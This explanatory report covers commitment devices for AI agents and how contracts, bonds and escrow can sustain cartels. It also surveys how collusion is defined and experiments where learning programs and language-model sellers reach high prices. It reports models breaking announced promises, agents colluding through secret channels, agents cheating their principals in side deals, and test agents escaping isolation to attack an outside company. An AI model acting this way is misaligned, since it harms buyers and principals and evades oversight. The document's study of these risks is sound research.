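# How commitment devices for AI agents can enable collusion against principals and third parties

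## Promises, principals and cartels

A commitment device prevents someone from breaking a promise, or penalises them for breaking it, so that others can rely on the promise. Examples include a signed contract and the deposit a tenant loses by wrecking the flat. Researchers now propose such devices for AI agents, which are programs, often built on a language model, that decide and act for a person or firm, called the principal. If their promises held, agents that buy, sell and negotiate could make deals with strangers. But these devices work for almost any promise, including one between two competitors to keep their prices up, or one between two agents to trade favours that harm their principals.

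Agents already trade for people on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's language model Claude bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first asked each employee what they would sell or buy and at what price. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without going back to a human for approval. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them. In parallel runs, a weaker model represented some employees and got them worse prices (a broken folding bike went for $38 instead of $65). People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them, so a principal may have little idea how well an agent has served them.

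Shops and shoppers are more careful about letting agents spend money. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). In a survey by the identity company Okta, only 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

The employees in Anthropic's market were colleagues, and their employer ran the market, so they had little reason to fear being cheated. Agents that meet on the open internet lack these assurances. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a promise a commitment only when backing out is impossible or would leave the promiser significantly worse off, and calls the commitment credible when others believe the promiser will follow through. Credibility matters because a secret penalty may keep an agent honest without reassuring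 anyone else. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines commitment as enforcement that changes incentives because people know about it.

Without enforcement, language models often break their public commitments. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six simple games. Each model saw the moves that all players, including itself, had publicly announced, then chose its actual move in private. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without any sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Some of those departures hurt no one. The experimenters wrote the announcements, and a model might take a promise more seriously if it had written it itself. Shi and colleagues doubt this but did not test it.

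### Two sellers

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each leaves its pricing to an agent. In every round, each agent picks a high or low price without knowing the other's choice. If only one agent picks the low price, its firm takes most of the customers. The buyers are a third party, meaning anyone affected by a deal who is neither a party to it nor the principal of a party. The table shows what everyone gains in a round.

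| Prices | Seller A | Seller B | Sellers together | Buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 6 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| A low, B high | 14 | 2 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| A high, B low | 2 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Both high | 10 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 28 |

If seller B prices high, seller A earns 14 by pricing low and 10 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 6 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. Pricing low earns A 4 more in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same reasoning applies to B.

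Both agents therefore price low. This is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, because a seller that switched to the high price would drop from 6 to 2. It is also the only equilibrium. When both price high, either seller can gain 4 by undercutting the other. When one prices high and the other low, the high-priced seller can move from 2 to 6 by lowering its price.

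Yet both sellers would rather have 10 than 6. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. Talking does not help the sellers, because they have no way to bind themselves to what they say. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that the players already know everything about the game, and each still prefers to defect (make the selfish choice) no matter what the other says or intends.

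This failure benefits the buyers, and it is how a market is supposed to work. Low is the competitive price, which results when each seller does the best it can against the other, and high is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Competitors who limit competition to share monopoly profit form a cartel. A cartel here would raise the sellers' joint profit from 12 to 20, a gain of 8, and cut what the buyers get from 20 to 8, a loss of 12. The other 4 that the buyers lose goes to nobody. In a real market, it would come from customers who would buy at the low price but not at the high one.

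Researchers who study cooperation between AI agents use this same game, usually without a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Multiplying these payoffs by 4 and adding 2 gives the sellers' columns in the table without changing the incentives, so defecting corresponds to undercutting the other seller. In single rounds of this and three similar games, the recent models defected almost every time. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

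### When the sellers meet again

Real sellers set prices week after week, so a seller deciding whether to undercut today has to consider how rivals may respond tomorrow. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a seller gives to a profit one round from now compared with the same profit today. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next round counts as 9 today. Any chance that there will be no next round lowers δ.

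Let both agents follow a simple rule, which game theorists call grim trigger: price high until somebody prices low, then price low for ever after. A seller that sticks to the high price earns

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts gets 14 once, and then 6 in every later round:

14 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ, and so δ ≥ 0.5. Undercutting earns 4 extra now and costs 4 in every later round, so it pays only if the seller values all future rounds together less than the present one. At δ = 0.8, keeping the high price is worth 50 and undercutting is worth 38. At δ = 0.4, keeping it is worth about 16.7 and undercutting is worth 18, so the high price cannot be sustained.

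The threat is also credible. Once both sellers have switched permanently to the low price, neither gains by returning to the high price alone, so carrying out the punishment is itself an equilibrium.

This result requires that the sellers not know which round is the last. If they did, both would undercut in that round because no retaliation could follow, so both would also undercut in the round before, and so on back to the first. Tewolde and colleagues avoided the problem by continuing each repeated game with probability 0.8 after every round, well above the 0.5 that their prisoner's dilemma also requires. Sellers must also notice undercutting quickly. If a seller can undercut for two rounds before its rival reacts, it collects the extra 4 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71. Even very patient sellers may never reach the high price, because pricing low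 in every round remains an equilibrium at any δ.

### What a device adds

Repetition does not help agents that meet only once or cannot see what the other did, but a commitment device can. In the two-seller example, a seller gains at most 4 by breaking the deal. Suppose each agent must pay a fine of 5 whenever it prices low. Undercutting now yields 9 instead of 14, less than the 10 from staying high, and answering a low price with another low price yields 1, less than the 2 from staying high. The high price is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even in a single round. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls a device like this fine "soft" because it changes the incentives, and contrasts it with a "hard" device that removes the option altogether, such as a pricing program that cannot enter the low price.

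Proposals for AI agents repeatedly use four kinds of commitment device. The first is the binding contract, which sets payments or penalties that the parties cannot escape once they have agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests contracts that language-model agents negotiate themselves. Its premise is that other agents have little reason to believe an agent's promises, because the agent has to put its principal's interests first.

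Escrow and bonds put money at risk. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the money and releases it when agreed conditions are met. A bond is a deposit that its owner loses if they break a promise. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests having agents post bonds, which they forfeit if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently.

Code that others can read is a commitment device with no good human equivalent, because one program can, in principle, inspect another before dealing with it and see what the other will do. Hammond and colleagues describe the theory as promising but say practical applications are still missing.

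Another commitment device is reputation tied to an identity, a record of past conduct that future partners can look up. It makes encounters with many strangers somewhat like one long repeated game. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such records but notes that without a persistent identity, an agent with a bad history can return under a new name. Sun and colleagues think identity checks are an impractical remedy for collusion for much the same reason, since a bot can multiply its identities more easily than a person can.

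### The same problem on both sides of the law

The sellers' pricing game has the same payoffs as a joint project in which two firms each choose whether to do their share of the work or skimp on it. If both do their share, each earns 10; if both skimp, each earns 6; if only one skimps, it earns 14 and its partner earns 2. But in the joint project, no buyer loses 12 when the partners keep their deal. A fine of 5 for breaking the deal sustains both the honest project and the cartel, because it changes the parties' payoffs without taking buyers' losses into account.

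People who recommend these devices know that they can enable collusion. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for escrow, smart contracts (programs on a shared ledger that hold assets and carry out an agreement's terms automatically) and similar tools, but warns that better cooperation between agents could harm people outside the group. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends persistent identities and forfeitable bonds, along with monitoring to catch clusters of agents that fix prices. When Tewolde and colleagues let their models agree on binding payments to one another, average earnings across the four games rose from 7% to 80% of the way from what the models would earn if everyone defected to what they would earn if everyone cooperated. In a game with buyers, a similar rise could give sellers most of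 a cartel's profit, although the models in the experiment had no buyers to consider and might have acted differently if they had.

Cartels may even have more to gain from such tools than honest firms do, because an honest firm can already sue a partner that cheats. A cartel member can't sue over an illegal agreement, so it has more need for enforcement that works without a court.

How much it would gain depends on how far cheating is what holds cartels back. Many economists since George Stigler, writing in 1964, have assumed that the temptation to undercut undermines most of them. The record is less tidy. Across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed, cheating and poor monitoring did break up some cartels, but new competitors and the need to adjust the deal to changing conditions were bigger threats. The average cartel in *What Determines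 Cartel Success?* lasted about five years. Members put real effort into keeping one another in line: in about 20 European Commission cases from 2000 to 2004, Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, found them monitoring prices and, more importantly, sales, punishing cheats, and using buy-backs to compensate members. (These are cartels that the authorities caught, and the ones they missed may have run differently.)

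Real cartels do not behave much like grim trigger either. A research summary from the American Economic Association describes members of cartels in citric acid, flavour enhancers and sugar who caught their partners cheating and let them off in return for a promise to be more faithful. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a later statistical study by Levenstein and Suslow, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that resorted to punishment were more likely to. The second result may partly reflect that cartels punish when they are already failing. Still, the study suggests that a cartel might benefit more from using an automatic contract to move compensation between members than from using it to fine cheats. Neither use would keep out a new seller who had not signed the contract and was willing to charge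 the low price.

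## What makes an agreement between agents collusive

Collusion is coordination that benefits the parties at the expense of a third party or a principal. The commitment device alone does not determine whether a deal is collusive, because the same fine can secure a cartel or an honest joint project.

Hammond and colleagues say that collusion has no universal definition, and they describe AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In the classic cases, the cooperation is also secret and breaks some law, rule or ethical standard. They expect AI agents to fit these cases poorly, partly because it is hard to say that a simple trading program intends anything. The line between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they only react to each other, may also blur, since a common cause can lead two agents to act in concert. The word "unwanted" also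 leaves open whose wishes count, since a cartel's members want to cooperate.

### A formal definition

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper that Hammond co-wrote, defines collusion more exactly, by its effects on payoffs. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) restate the definition and its reasoning in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. People usually expect collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the last, because the harm is the same without secrecy or intent, and they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

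A joint policy describes how all the agents behave in every situation. Let π be a baseline policy, π′ the policy under suspicion, and U(π) a player's expected payoff under π. Pick at least two colluders and at least one victim, with nobody in both groups. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if

U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are equilibria.

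In the two-seller example, the baseline is both sellers pricing low, and the buyers count as a player with no moves. Both sellers pricing high is weakly collusive because it raises each seller's payoff from 6 to 10 and lowers the buyers' payoff from 20 to 8. It is not strongly collusive in a single round, because either seller would rather undercut. In repeated play with a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, grim trigger and always pricing low are both equilibria, so the cartel also meets the strong definition.

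Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, applied the weak version of the definition to a bluffing card game between four language-model players. Their baseline was the same game with no secret tools offered. When two of the players had a private channel, their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80, and the victims' fell from 3.89 to 3.06. This drop of less than a point qualifies because the definition counts any loss. Zeng and Rudzicz did not apply the strong version because language models need not play equilibria.

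Rose and colleagues object that the definition requires known payoffs, while language models may not have coherent preferences. They point to an incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolation, built their own channels and coordinated attacks on an outside company, Hugging Face. No agent ended up worse off, but it is unclear whether any ended up better off. The objection is weaker for sellers, because their payoff can simply be profit, regardless of the pricing program's preferences. It is much stronger for an agent that does another agent a favour, because there may be no record of what the helping agent gained.

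### The baseline problem

The weak definition puts no restriction on the baseline π, and the choice of baseline can determine whether an agreement counts as collusive. If a cartel has charged the high price for years and the baseline is its own prices last year, nobody has gained or lost anything, so the cartel is not collusive. If the baseline is instead that sellers charge only what the goods cost them and buyers keep the whole 32, ordinary competition at the low price counts as collusion, because each seller gains 6 and the buyers lose 12.

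The strong definition rules out that second baseline, since a seller charging only its costs would do better to raise its price. It still allows the first, because grim trigger at the high price is itself an equilibrium of the repeated game. Economists settle the matter by convention, defining competitive prices as those that come from an equilibrium of the single-round game (Hartline, 2026, *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*).

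Researchers often build this convention into their measurements. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) uses a scale on which 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the outcome that maximises joint profit. On such a scale, a seller earning 9 in the two-seller example scores (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75. An analyst who mistakenly put the competitive profit at 8 would score the same seller at 0.5.

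Commitment devices make the convention harder to apply because they can change the single-round game. Once the fine of 5 is in force, pricing high is each seller's best choice whatever the other does. Under a literal reading of the convention, the high price would then count as competitive and the buyers would have lost nothing. The baseline therefore has to come from the game before the parties adopted the device, with signing as one of their choices. If the fine binds only when both sign, it is an equilibrium for neither to sign and both to price low, and another for both to sign and price high. The second is strongly collusive relative to the first.

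Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that there may be no known baseline for competitive behaviour in new applications. When agents work for one organisation, competition is the wrong baseline because the organisation wants them to cooperate. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, instead measure how far a group of agents falls short of the best result it could have reached on the shared task.

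### Loyal agents and disloyal agents

"Collusion" covers two situations that need different remedies. In a cartel, the agents may be entirely loyal to their principals, earning them more money at outsiders' expense. In a side deal, an agent cheats its own principal. For example, a purchasing agent might pay 70 for something it could have bought for 60, in return for a high rating from the seller's agent that helps it get more work.

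The formal definition can miss the second situation. If each player's payoff is its principal's money, the seller gains 10 and the buyer loses 10. The definition requires two colluders, and only one player gains, so the deal looks like poor bargaining. It qualifies as collusion only if the rating counts as a gain for the purchasing agent.

Consent also affects side deals and cartels differently. A side deal becomes an ordinary deal if the principal knows about it and approves it. A cartel's principals would approve their agents' arrangement, but their approval would not help the buyers, who have no say in it. Requiring principals to approve every agreement between agents would therefore catch side deals but not cartels.

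The cheated principal is also better placed to complain than a cartel's buyers, since it can read the agent's records and dismiss it. It still has to suspect something, and the employees in Anthropic's market did not notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. A cartel's buyers know what they paid but not what they would have paid without the cartel. Each buyer may also have lost too little to make a complaint worthwhile, in which case a competition authority or a cartel member that turns on the others has to expose the cartel.

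Disloyal agents may also have less need for a commitment device. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents can collude when their interests already align with each other but conflict with what people want from them. Such agents have no temptation to undercut one another, so they don't need a bond or a contract to stop them. The purchasing agent in the example does need a commitment device, because it overpays before it gets its rating.

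### Intent, communication, harm and enforcement

A test based on intent covers human conspirators, including those whose plans fail, but not schemes that learning programs find for themselves. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that pricing algorithms learn to collude only when someone has coordinated their settings, which makes it explicit collusion by the designers. But two firms may have matching settings without coordinating, because they bought the same product.

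Rose and colleagues want a definition of collusion they can use to train a detector, and they make communication central to it. The members of a group must have communicated, directly or through others, and must then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. Ideally, the messages must also have caused the actions, but checking that means rerunning events without them. The test counts watching another agent's past actions as communication, so it can cover cartels that never exchange messages. Any two shops that can see each other's prices also meet this condition, so the test relies mostly on harm to distinguish collusion from ordinary behaviour.

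Counting only actual messages has the opposite fault. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that a legal focus on overt communication overlooks how learning algorithms come to coordinate. Messages can also suggest collusion that never happens. Nakamura and colleagues found "collusion on paper", where agents planned in text to collude and then often didn't.

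Defining collusion by harm alone would cover far too many agreements. If two delivery firms pool their vans and win customers from a third, both gain and the third loses, which is how competition is supposed to work. The definition would also miss conspiracies that fail and so harm no one.

Economists tend to look for enforcement. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, combine it with harm: agents collude if the threat of retaliation keeps them from deviating and a third party ends up worse off than in the single-round equilibrium. This test covers cartels that form without communication and excludes high prices that arise by accident. However, it would miss the cartel with the fine, because sellers bound by a contract never need to retaliate. Widening the test to any kind of enforcement would include that cartel, but the harm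 condition would still be needed to exclude the honest joint project.

Retaliation can also be hard to recognise. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) argues that undercutting a rival may not be punishment if the undercutter loses nothing in the short run. Grim trigger fits that description, because once the rival prices low, pricing low earns 6 and pricing high earns 2. A price that falls after a deviation and then climbs back is better evidence, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion.

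### Four hard cases

The table applies the four criteria to an ordinary cartel and to four less obvious arrangements.

| Arrangement | Intended? | Messages? | Who loses? | Enforced? | Collusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' cartel | Yes | Usually | Buyers | Yes | Yes |
| Buyers' club seeking a discount | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the sellers | Often | Depends on the baseline |
| Joint refusal of a fraudulent merchant | Yes | Yes | The merchant | Often | No |
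| Two agents that misread demand | No | No | Buyers | No | No |
| Favours no principal would mind | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Often | No |

Suppose a buyers' club refuses to buy from the two-seller cartel until both sellers price low. If it succeeds, the buyers go from 8 to 20 and each seller drops from 10 to 6. The buyers have colluded against the sellers if the baseline is the prices before the club formed, but the sellers have lost nothing they were entitled to if the baseline is the competitive price. In a market that was already competitive, the same club might be large enough to push the sellers below 6, which would make it a cartel of buyers. Or the discount may only pass on what the seller saves by making one large delivery, in which case nobody is harmed on any sensible baseline.

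The agents that refuse a fraudulent merchant might share a blacklist and post bonds that they lose if they buy from anyone on it. The merchant's income falls, and the members keep money that it would have taken. This agreement is weakly collusive if the baseline lets the fraud continue, but a reasonable baseline would give the merchant only what it could earn honestly. However, wholesalers could use the same kind of blacklist and bonds to cut off a discounter just for undercutting their regular customers. A cartel could use such a boycott against a newcomer that contracts among its own members cannot keep out.

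Sellers that misread demand can independently end up charging cartel prices. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore what rivals charge. In one simulated market, a seller's sales fall by 1 for each unit it adds to its price and rise by 0.4 for each unit its rival adds. When both raise their prices by 1, each seller's sales fall by only 0.6, so each underestimates how much its own price affects its sales. The competitive price is about 1.56, but if the two prices always moved together, each seller would arrive at about 2.08, the price a cartel would charge. In the simulations, some pairs ended near the competitive price, some near the cartel price and others in between.

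The high-priced pairs are collusive under the weak definition but not under the strong one, because either seller would cut its price if it understood the demand it faced. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices "spurious" collusion when they appear in markets where real collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium. Hartline argues that collusion requires both sides to be complicit and each to have had a reasonable alternative. That seems right, since these sellers did not coordinate, although their buyers may still need help.

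Hartline's longer survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), describes a seller that commits to a high price so that its rival will raise its own, and notes that nobody can tell this seller from one that sets a high price out of ignorance. The survey proposes auditing whether each seller behaves competitively, whatever the reason.

Harmless favours between agents look much like side deals to an outsider. Two scheduling agents might swap a meeting room on Tuesday for one on Thursday, each knowing that an agent that fails to return favours will stop getting them. Neither principal loses anything, so the swap is not collusive. It could still count as collusion under the definition in *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which treats collusion as an agent's failure to stick to its assigned role because of its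 dealings with other agents. And if another team was next in line for the Tuesday room, that team loses out. An agent also can't be sure that its principal wouldn't mind the swap unless it asks.

### Why the terms are not enough

A rule based only on an agreement's form can take into account what each party promises, under what conditions, and the penalty for a breach. Suppose the terms are that no member will trade at a price worse for it than P, and that any member that does so forfeits 5. These terms describe the cartel if two sellers sign them, and the buyers' club if the buyers facing that cartel sign them. The rule must treat both agreements alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The same problem arises with the two blacklists, and with "I give way now and you give way later", which describes both the room swap and the purchasing agent's side deal.

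Adding detail to the rule would not help, because the terms in each pair can match word for word. The differences lie in what the price would otherwise have been, whether the merchant was honest, and what the principals wanted. The sellers that misread demand have no agreement, so a rule about form would not classify them as colluding. That is correct, but the buyers still pay the high price.

Rules about form are easy to apply and predict, and a flat ban on price agreements between competitors catches many cartels. But applying such a ban requires knowing that the signatories compete, which is a fact about the market and may not appear in the terms. A smart contract that holds bonds for two anonymous agents can carry out the terms perfectly without any record that the agents are competitors.

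## Pricing algorithms that reach high prices without an agreement

Sellers with no contract, bond or shared record can still keep prices high if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. The grim trigger calculation shows that this can work for patient sellers, but it does not show that pricing programs would arrive at such a strategy. Economists have tested whether they do by running them in simulated markets, usually with no way to communicate and no instruction to collude.

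Many of these experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. The sellers' products are similar but not identical, so a seller that undercuts takes many of its rivals' customers but not all of them. A seller that charges pᵢ sells

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

units, where the sum covers every seller and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

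With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each seller earns 0.22 a round when both charge the competitive price and 0.34 when both charge the monopoly price. If one stays at the monopoly price, the other does best by charging 1.66, which earns it 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20. In general, grim trigger sustains the high price when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N),

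where D is the profit from the best undercut, C the profit when everyone keeps the high price, and N the profit at the competitive price. The earlier two-seller example gives (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.5, and this market gives about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so their sellers had ample reason to keep a high price if they could find one.

### Learning by trial and error

Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates and corrects it through experience. Each row of the table stands for the prices that both sellers charged in the last round, and each column for a price the program could charge now. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price and then choosing as well as the program knows how. After each round, the program revises the entry it has just used:

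new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the new row).

The learning rate α sets how far one round can move an estimate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reuses the method with α = 0.15.

With the profits from the earlier two-seller example and δ = 0.95, suppose a seller's entry for pricing high after both sellers priced high is 150. If both price high again, the seller earns 10 and returns to the same row, so the entry moves towards 10 + 0.95 × 150 = 152.5. It rises only to about 150.4, which is why learning takes so long. If the seller undercuts instead, it earns 14 but lands in a row where its rival has reacted. If the best entry there is 120, the estimate for undercutting moves towards 14 + 0.95 × 120 = 128. After enough such rounds, the program ranks the high price above the low one. The punishment for undercutting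 is the price with the highest entry in the rival's own table after a cut, and nobody has to program it.

A Q-learner usually charges the price with the highest entry in its table, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time passes. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once the top-ranked price in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. By then, their sellers had reached prices well above the competitive level. The sellers answered a price cut with their own cuts, which faded over several rounds until the high price returned. Tran and Yu (2026) simulated such sellers again in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found profits 86% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When they forced one seller to cut its price, its rival cut 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first seller lost money overall.

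A second replication casts doubt on how well this punishment deters. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) confirms that undercutting for one round loses money in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, calculated against each partner's finished table, gained 17.5% on average. The sellers kept their prices high because they had stopped experimenting, and a rival that planned ahead could have profited by breaking the arrangement. Pairing sellers that had learned in separate runs removed 80% of the coordination, so each seller had adapted to its own partner rather than learning to collude in general.

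It is also unclear how many firms would use such a program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and cites experiments in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. In a 2021 experiment by Hettich, which the review *Algorithmic collusion* summarises, a neural-network version of Q-learning learned to collude faster than the original, but profits fell quickly as the number of sellers grew. With ten sellers, profits were still slightly above the competitive level.

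### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Where two stations competed locally, their margins (the gap between price and cost) rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (Maymin, 2026) cites the study for a 9% rise in margins.

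If the software had only forecast demand better, a lone adopter should have gained as well. The higher margins therefore probably came from how the programs affected each other. The programs might have learned to retaliate, or they might have misread demand in the same way, like the sellers that Wu and Zeevi simulated. Differences in speed can also raise prices without any retaliation. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. Margins alone also don't show whether the stations' owners had an understanding.

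### Language models as sellers

Language models remove one obstacle to using such programs because they don't need long training in the market where they will work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in Calvano's market. Each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program.

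Fish and colleagues instructed all the agents to maximise long-run profit, but they tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 pairs of agents for each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version already knew that lower prices sell more, and answered correctly when asked. The reminder in the second version therefore seems to have changed what agents paid attention to.

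In a third version, the agents were asked to prefer earlier profits. For a rational seller, this lowers the discount factor δ and makes collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The result also held with a different model, as pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 1.79 in February 2026.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, mostly as something to avoid. They then rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with one of these sentences. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Concern about price wars therefore raises prices, but this effect explains only part of the gap between the competitive price and the agents' prices.

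Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave two firms two products and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents decide how much of each to supply. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, the agents divided the market, each withdrawing from the product its rival could make more cheaply. Competition would also lead each firm to specialise somewhat in the product it makes more cheaply. Specialisation becomes harmful when a firm gives up sales that would still have been profitable, because the remaining supplier can then charge more.

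### More sellers and mixed models

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers and did ten runs for each market size. The sellers were agents based on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instructed to discount future profits at δ = 0.95. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The table's round counts and average prices come from these experiments, and the other columns follow from the demand formula.

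| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above competitive price | δ that grim trigger needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.62 |

The number of rounds measures only how long the sellers' prices took to line up, including the 100 rounds of waiting, but Keppo and colleagues treat it as the time the sellers took to start colluding. Prices also lined up between pairs told to care only about the current round, after 159 rounds and at the competitive price. With five sellers, prices never lined up in any run, but they were still above the competitive level. Five competing sellers would charge about 1.31, and even the lowest price in the final round,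 which is what the table gives for five sellers, was on average about 15% higher than that. The paper puts the five-seller price only 3% above the competitive level because it compares every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47.

Larger groups struggled because the sellers had trouble settling on a price and trusting each other to keep it. In their written reasons, agents in groups of three expressed confidence, while those in groups of five expressed increasing worry about undercutting. Impatience cannot explain their trouble, since even five sellers need a discount factor (δ) of only 0.62 to sustain collusion, far below the 0.95 in their instructions. The three-seller groups may also have been lucky that their monopoly price is a round number.

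Differences between two sellers can weaken collusion as well. When one seller cared about the future and the other only about the current round, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, it fell to 1.58. Keppo and colleagues explain the second result with a version of the grim trigger condition in which the rival detects a price cut only with probability ρ:

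δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

In the earlier two-seller example, this becomes δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ). The minimum δ is 0.5 if a seller's price cuts are always detected and 0.8 if they are detected a quarter of the time.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented prices from settling. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference to the final price, as the larger model led and the smaller one came to follow. Keppo and colleagues also tried GPT-5-mini, whose pairs averaged 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. At 2.31, buyers would be worse off than under a cartel, and two sellers would earn about 0.24 each, barely more than the 0.22 they would earn at the competitive price.

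In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee mixed models from four companies in four-seller markets. He used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. In each market, all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two another, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of these 11 line-ups 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit, markets with four Claude sellers averaged 0.79, four Gemini sellers 0.72 and four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. Four GPT sellers scored −0.15 because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

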